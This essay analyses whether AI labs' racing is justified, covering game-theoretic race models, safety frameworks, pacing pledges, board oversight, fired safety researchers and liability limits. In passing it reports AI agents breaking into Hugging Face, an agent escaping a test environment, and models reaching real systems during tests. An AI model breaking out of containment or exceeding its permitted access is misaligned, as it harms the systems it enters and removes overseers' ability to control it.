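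Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because of its computing power. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. But he warns that the American lead is illusory if rivals can distil or steal the models. A lab that cites China as a reason to hurry should therefore be able to show that it protects its own models well, since its progress may otherwise pass to China.

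The danger from China is at most a reason for the US as a whole not to slow down too much. It does not follow that any particular company has to race, because if one American lab slows down and the other two keep going, China does not take the lead.

### Whether the rival is more dangerous

"Worse" can mean more likely to lose control of AI or more likely to misuse it. Musk's fear of a dictatorship was about misuse, and so is much of the worry about China. A careful lab in a dictatorship might be less likely to lose control of its AI than a careless one in a democracy. If two labs are equally likely to lose control, the argument for building it first depends entirely on who would hold the resulting power.

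In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) separate the claim that a country should race out of self-interest from the claim that it should race because its victory would be much better for the world. The "someone worse" argument applies the second claim to a company. They think both claims fail, partly because a race creates dangers however careful the winner is. For example, a government that believes AGI would let a rival dominate it has a reason to attack before the rival develops it. A lab that counts only the chance of its own system going wrong would leave this risk of attack out of its 15%.

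The public record on loss of control gives little support to founders' claims about themselves. OpenAI began with safety as a basic requirement, yet its agents caused the most serious incident any lab has disclosed. Anthropic's models also got into real systems during tests. Google has disclosed nothing comparable, which could mean that it is safer, has looked less hard, or has said less. Until all labs report incidents by the same rules, nobody can rank their safety with much confidence, and a lab's belief that it is the safest deserves little weight.

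### What new labs did to the pace

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2021 the company had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not opened to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own public chatbot about ten weeks later. This is strong evidence that OpenAI, which its founders intended as a safer alternative to Google, made Google release products sooner. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI sped up the underlying research, which was already moving quickly.

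By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it. It began selling Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had made such products common. That supports Amodei's claim that the company has given up chunks of its commercial lead for its mission. But it shows how little one lab's restraint can achieve, because a competitor released a chatbot within the year anyway.

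### Why the cost of disaster can cancel

The belief that a rival will go ahead regardless has an odd consequence, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works out for two parties that are both able to deploy AGI. Take an invented example with two firms. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. Deployment costs 10. The AI works 80% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each firm 1,000. For each firm, the expected results are:

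- deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- letting the rival deploy: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both firms would be better off if neither deployed, which would leave them at zero. But a firm that is sure its rival will deploy gets −130 if it goes first and −200 if it doesn't, so it tries to deploy first. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead, the results are −1,930 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 70.

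The size of the disaster makes no difference because it appears on both sides. With *π* for the chance that the AI works, *V* for the prize, *D* for the cost of disaster and *I* for the cost of deployment, the advantage of going first is

[*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*] − [−(1 − *π*)*D*] = *πV* − *I*.

The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a firm deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the upper end rises to about 2,500. A worse disaster widens the range of bad gambles that firms will take, without deterring them.

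If a firm thinks it is safer than its rival, the size of the possible disaster matters again, and it gives the firm a reason to hurry. Suppose the firm believes the rival's AI would work only 75% of the time. Letting the rival go first now means an expected loss of 250, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 120. The paper calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". With a disaster of 10,000, the premium would be 500, so the people most afraid of AI would have the strongest reason to build it quickly. Two firms can each believe they are the safer one, and both will then speed up, although at least one of them is wrong.

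The cancellation depends on the rival deploying just as soon and just as dangerously whatever the firm does. The model lets AI become safer with time, but it compares going first with going second at the same moment, so waiting adds no safety in that comparison. Suppose that when one firm holds back, the other feels less pressure, takes longer, and raises its chance of success from 80% to 90%. Letting the other firm go first then has an expected payoff of −0.1 × 1,000 = −100, which is better than −130.

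In general, holding back is the better choice if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than (*πV* − *I*)/*D*. This threshold is 7 percentage points in the example, and 0.7 points if the disaster costs 10,000. The cost of disaster therefore matters again, because a worse disaster means that a smaller reduction in risk justifies waiting. A lab leader who says that restraint is pointless is making a factual claim that their own pace has almost no effect on how carefully others work. That claim is hard to reconcile with a race to the top, which assumes that the lab strongly influences others.

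The result also depends on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If the second firm keeps a 20% share of the prize, the advantage of going first falls from 70 to 38. The paper adds that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could weigh the disaster normally again. Near the end of the race, though, a laggard might learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose and be tempted to deploy an unsafe system.

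The paper predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. That prediction already looks too strong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused part of its training, and Parrack reports that it also cancelled a release. These steps delayed the company by weeks or months. They don't show that the whole industry slowed down, but a warning did change the behaviour of at least one company.

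### Whether joint restraint is available

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, only if the danger is small. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose neither side gains or loses anything if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone has a probability *q* of disaster, in which it loses *D*, and otherwise gains *W*. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), the same limit that a firm with no rivals would apply to its own gamble. Above that limit, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and both Amodei and Musk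 have given estimates of about 10% or higher.

Racing can continue above the limit if either side is sure the other will build, or if the two sides disagree about the danger or the value of winning. A side that puts the danger at 2%, or expects winning to bring it something immensely valuable, would still want to race. One commenter on the essay pointed out that for a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing, the gain from winning could be almost as large as the loss from disaster, which would put the limit close to 50%.

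Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is certain to, since each side's choices affect the other's. In a 2015 email, Altman went from the claim that nobody could stop AI to the idea of building it first. He did not address slowing AI down, which is easier than stopping it.

The possibility that competing labs would agree to slow down is harder to ignore now. Parrack reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk, who head three of those labs, all called for pacing in September 2026. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he has proposed laws that would limit how fast every American lab can move. Since all three have publicly said they want to go slower, none of them can simply assert that the others would never agree. An agreement among American companies would not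 bind China, however.

### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

Philosophers debated "if I don't do it, someone else will" long before AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health with a family to support and few job prospects. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

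If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as distinct from other people's. George's opposition to the weapons is part of what his life is about, and Williams thought that asking him to set it aside because of another man's plans attacks his integrity.

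The comparison with George supports the labs less than it first appears to. George does good by taking a job that a keener chemist would have filled, and then working slowly. A frontier lab adds a competitor rather than replacing one, and must work fast to have any influence on the other labs. An AI researcher who joins an existing lab and works on safety is much closer to George.

Jonathan Glover took the argument more seriously than Williams did, in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought that if the outcome really would be the same, it is hard to say what is wrong with the act by looking at its consequences. But he also thought people are too quick to assume the outcome would be the same, because they forget how their example affects others. For example, another researcher could easily fill Jacob Coxon's post at Anthropic, but his resignation led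 a senior colleague to say publicly how likely he thought extinction was, though this doesn't show that it slowed any lab.

Glover also rejected the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit has taken, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover argued that a tiny harm counts for its share of the total. Similarly, ten labs might each truthfully say that their arrival brought dangerous AI forward by only a month, but together they may have brought it forward by most of a year.

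Glover's questions are more useful to an official than Williams's. Integrity may be a good reason for George to refuse, but his refusal doesn't protect anyone if the keener chemist takes the job. The public needs to know whether the lab's presence makes disaster less likely.

### The strongest defence of the labs

The labs' best argument doesn't depend on their rivals being malicious. Several companies are already building powerful AI, and nobody has yet made them stop. If everyone who worries about the danger refused to take part, the people left at the frontier would be those who worry least. A careful lab can also press for rules that bind its competitors, and a government may listen more readily because those rules would cost the lab money.

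A further argument is that safety research needs frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out two reasons: findings about weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the safety research themselves. Amodei argues that carefully built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. On this view, a lab that abstained would give up its influence and its ability to learn how to make AI safe, and the world would still get the same technology at about the same time.

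This is a good argument for having careful people close to the most capable models. It is a weaker argument for starting a new lab, and weaker still for trying to lead. Safety researchers can study a rival's model if they have access to it, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI set the terms. A lab could also stay a few months behind the leaders and still learn most of what it needs to know, though it would lose some influence and revenue.

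The defence is therefore most convincing for a lab that keeps up with the frontier without advancing it, shares its safety methods with competitors, and supports limits that would apply to itself. Its leaders should also be able to say what would persuade them that the argument no longer holds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can rely on that only if they know what evidence would convince the company and who would make it stop.

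## Checking whether a lab's promise to hold back will bind

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible costs the company nothing today, because Anthropic decides for itself what it believes. A promise binds only if the company would keep it after its interests had changed, and that usually takes someone else who can enforce it. An official can put five questions to any promise of restraint:

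- What triggers it? A test score or a date is hard to argue with, while "unacceptable risk" is easy to reinterpret under pressure.
- Who can invoke it? Managers with a release date to meet are badly placed to call a halt.
- Who can verify it? Outsiders can see a product launch but not the start of a training run.
- What does breaking it cost? A fine or a loss of staff deters a lab only if it outweighs the gain from going ahead.
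- Does it lapse if a rival goes ahead? If so, it gives the least protection when the race is closest.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

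That trigger is less exact than it sounds, because OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's odds from the outside and accept that the competitor's values were sound. Nobody outside the company can make it do either. While the leading labs are only months apart, each can also claim that no rival is about to build AGI first. The same charter calls for OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so the people who would have to admit the company had fallen behind are also responsible for preventing that.

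OpenAI would suffer little more than embarrassment if it broke the promise. It might not even have been able to keep it, because Microsoft obtained a veto over such a merger in 2019. The charter's one unusual strength is that a competitor's progress would make OpenAI stop, whereas in labs' later promises such progress is more often a reason to carry on.

### Safety frameworks and their rival clauses

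The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more specific. Each sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them.

Anthropic has loosened its commitment to pause training since its first policy in September 2023. That policy required the company to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. The trigger was fairly concrete, because Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It would relax the rule only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading for catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

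In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would add little to the risk by doing so. In that case it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it replaced the general promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

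One fair defence of these changes is that a company that would lose too much by keeping a promise will probably break it, so a weaker promise may be more honest. But the argument from 2024 has the flaw that Glover's bandits illustrate, because several labs can each truthfully say they add little to the risk, even if together they add a lot.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a "high-risk" system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would make any change cautiously and openly, Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports. It also promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes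 its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

If three labs with clauses like OpenAI's each promise to stay a little more careful than a careless competitor, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them without any lab breaking its promise. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers pause together instead. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the relevant work, other developers would hear of it and pause theirs too, and all would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. A lab that reported a failure would fall less far behind its competitors than if it paused alone, which gives it more reason to be honest, but the scheme still needs a way to catch a lab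 that hides a failure.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a lab follows its framework. Digital Watch relays reports that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and ran some checks on earlier versions of its models, not the ones it released. OpenAI denies that it is lowering its standards.

The law gives the frameworks some force. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish one, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. That maximum is about 1/81,000 of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A lab can also avoid the fine by rewriting its framework before it acts.

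### Boards, trusts and safety teams

A board can enforce a promise against management's wishes only if it can withstand the reaction. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that its governing non-profit "can override any for-profit interests". That November the board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Three board members focused on safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

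The 2023 dispute was not a direct test of restraint, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and was not trying to stop a particular model. It did show that a board with full legal power over a chief executive may be unable to use that power if staff and investors side with the executive. Pressure from employees can restrain management, as the petition for pacing suggests, but in 2023 it worked against the board that was supposed to oversee management.

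Anthropic's trust, which elects part of the company's board, has not faced such a test in public. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. An official would want to know whether that provision survived the stock market listing.

Safety teams inside a company have less protection than a board, because management can reorganise them. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, The Next Web reported. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) disputed this, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety. Either way, OpenAI could reorganise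 the team without asking anyone outside the company.

In 2024, OpenAI gave its board-level Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release. That power would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in came from models OpenAI never planned to release.

### The September essay and the replies to it

The break-in changed what the labs were promising. That summer OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In August the company introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

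Less than a month later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

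Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models can, he argued, so even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents.
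2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. This was the least demanding step for the company, and any limit on its speed would have to wait for others. But Amodei also had a good reason to start there, since nobody can trust an agreement on speed without some way to see inside the labs. He admitted that although Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that long reports are not necessarily complete.

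Altman answered within days. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a lab otherwise could, but said it does not mean stopping. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman replied that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they start earning public confidence.

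Altman also conceded that the older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, not on what happens while a lab develops them. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. This puts the check at the right stage, but OpenAI writes the argument itself.

He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a competitor behaves badly. An official could ask whether the company will now delete the clause.

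*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's essay. A lab gives up nothing by expressing such approval until it changes its training schedule.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft, and no incident had prompted the delay.

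Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is too slow, and that it is moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

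Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In February, Anthropic had promised to delay if it was ahead and thought the risk significant. It now leads or nearly leads the field, so the autumn's steps are roughly what that promise would have required.

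On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI said it had again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a consequence for breaking the rules.

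| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who could check | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Alignment and security below a standard Anthropic set | Anthropic | Staff and embedded evaluators | Anthropic acted alone |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Staff and embedded evaluators | Anthropic acted alone, as an experiment |
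| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None, since access is continuous | Anthropic | The evaluators | Anthropic acted alone |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A measured threshold, not yet set | Not settled | Nobody named | Every lab would have to adopt them |

All of these promises are voluntary, so a lab that breaks one mainly risks its reputation. Anthropic's listing adds a legal risk, because US law punishes public companies that mislead investors about important facts. Shareholders could sue if Anthropic had announced a delay that was not happening, but they would have a much weaker case if it truthfully announced in January that it had changed its mind.

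Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, asked how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days.

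The group estimated this with a model of how AI gradually takes over AI research. In the model, Anthropic delays the pretraining run but continues its research, and that assumption explains most of the result. Researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models during the six weeks, then apply what they have learned to the large run. Two to three days is about 5 to 7% of 42, so the estimate implies that Anthropic recovers nearly all of the lost time. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of it, though he may be thinking of when the next model is ready, not of when some later model becomes dangerous. Lifland himself thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate.

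In the same model, the wait before a new AI system is used in the research matters more, because that wait recurs with each generation and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

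These figures are also medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he assumes, generously by his own account, that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that it stays in force throughout the period when AI takes over the research, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

The forecast rests on many judgements about how AI research works, and nobody has been able to check it against events. Its authors also favour pausing AI research as soon as possible, so they are not neutral about small steps. The comparison is still useful to an official choosing between rules. A rule about when a lab can use its newest model for research could do much more than a delay to one training run, which looks dramatic but may do little.

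The calculation counts only time, but Anthropic said its purpose was to use that time. If the company makes its weights much harder to steal, it reduces the risk that a less careful developer will get them, and the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't include that benefit.

### Whether a company should pace itself

Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes but thinks Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing.

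Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company, and that one who earns the same will probably be paid by people who have invested in it. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. METR admits that it depends on good relations with companies, which supports his argument.

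Other critics think Anthropic has promised too little. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the complaint that the employees who signed July's letter were asking Washington to halt work that their own industry could halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the safety standard Anthropic is pulling others towards is "still woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic's presence at the front speeds everyone up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, which no company or country can provide alone.

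The reply is that unilateral steps make binding rules possible. If a legislator proposes a waiting period, opponents will say it would cripple the industry, but a lab that has tried one can show what effect it had. Lifland, who wants far more, agrees that the 14-day wait is good practice for a longer one. Embedded evaluators could also let each lab see that the others had slowed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race can end at some limit only if labs can see this. After Amodei's first essay, the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

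In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and suggested that labs use it to set common limits. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs rarely share such figures, so each company gave something up. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a more capable model.

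The reply to Karpf is strongest when a lab asks for rules stricter than its own practice, as Amodei does in calling for a law with a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. The reply is weakest if voluntary steps persuade legislators that they don't need a law. Gan's model suggests they would still need one, because one careful lab achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic could help by publishing what it lost through the 14-day wait and any exceptions it made.

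### Insiders as a check, and OpenAI's dismissals

Until outsiders have a right to inspect a lab, they mostly depend on its employees to tell them whether it has kept its word. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and might be calling a natural gap a pause. Another replied that if the company were using the pause as cover, someone inside would say so. That is plausible only if employees can speak out without losing their jobs.

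On 8 October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published their letter about their dismissal by OpenAI. The company replied the next day that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

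The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

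The two accounts conflict more over motive than over events. The researchers may have broken a rule, and that rule may also have hindered outside scrutiny. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including some that would help a thief or a competitor, and it can't let each employee decide which ones to share. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting the dispute as about safety. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policy and the messages.

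The effect on other employees depends much less on who is right. A researcher who doesn't know which conversation with an evaluator led to Korbak losing his job has a reason to say less in all of them. The three wrote that they feared this effect on a culture that had encouraged open disagreement, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

OpenAI had earlier dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Three such reports from former employees and the press don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, and the company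 still employs many people who criticise it openly, including those who signed the petition for pacing.

Embedded evaluators will learn much more if staff know in advance what they may tell an evaluator. An official could ask each lab for its written rule on what employees can share with evaluators without asking permission, and ask who outside management reviews the dismissal of any employee who has shared information this way.

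## Tracing who would pay if the gamble failed

If a lab breaks its promises and people get hurt, a court can still order it to pay. The prospect of paying also gives the lab a reason to take care. Both effects weaken once the damage exceeds what the lab owns.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could order. Suppose a lab's next project has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the lab has $100 billion to pay with. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a precaution that removed the danger would be worth up to that much. But the lab can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it considers only its finances, it will reject any precaution that costs more than $1 billion. This cap helps explain why a firm's threshold for acceptable risk can be so far above the public's.

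The lab has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster than to prevent one. A safeguard that cut the damage from $500 billion to $250 billion would save the public $2.5 billion on average but save the lab nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. A judgment-proof lab will therefore tend to neglect containment and emergency plans even more than prevention.

For a sense of scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the US. *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025) points out that after extinction there would be "no humans left to sue", so a rule that only makes companies pay after a disaster can't deter them from risking extinction.

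### What Anthropic could pay with

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 shows how much money a leading lab can have. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. Some news reports give $81 billion for the public offering, which leaves out extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the sale, so the total afterwards was probably close to $250 billion.

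That is about twice the cost of Katrina. Friedman wrote in October 2025 that no AI firm was likely to be able to cover a catastrophe of that size. He was probably right at the time, but Anthropic now could, at least on paper. The share sale also gives Anthropic more reason to be careful, because its expected loss from a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage has risen from about $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion. But its money would cover less than 2% of the cost of another pandemic.

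Victims might not get all of Anthropic's cash, because suppliers could claim it too. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times its cash. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are also paid before people claiming damages. The company could raise more money by selling new shares, since its offering price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). But that depends on investors expecting large profits, and they might not after one of its models had caused a catastrophe.

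Shareholders would lose their money first, but they can't lose more than they invested, and they have little control over the risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which would make it a weaker check than its power over the board suggests.

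### A prospectus written for investors

That filing contains Anthropic's prospectus. In it, the company acknowledges concerns, "both within our organization" and outside it, that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Its length is weak evidence of unusual candour, because a filing by the quantum-computing company Quantinuum had 50,400 words on risk. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the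 danger to sound like a normal company.

Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" explaining, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

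Some of his examples of missing harms, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have little to do with Anthropic. But the judgment-proof problem supports his main point. Once a disaster has bankrupted the company, further damage costs shareholders nothing, so a document written for them doesn't have to distinguish $500 billion of damage from $16 trillion, even though people outside the company need to know the difference. Anthropic also can't argue that it answers only to investors, because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

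### Insurers and customers

Insurance could add to the money available for victims, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer", and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss far smaller than a catastrophe would cause.

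Insurers can cover house fires because only a few of their customers' houses burn in a year. AI is harder to insure because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, and a single flaw could harm all of them at once. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

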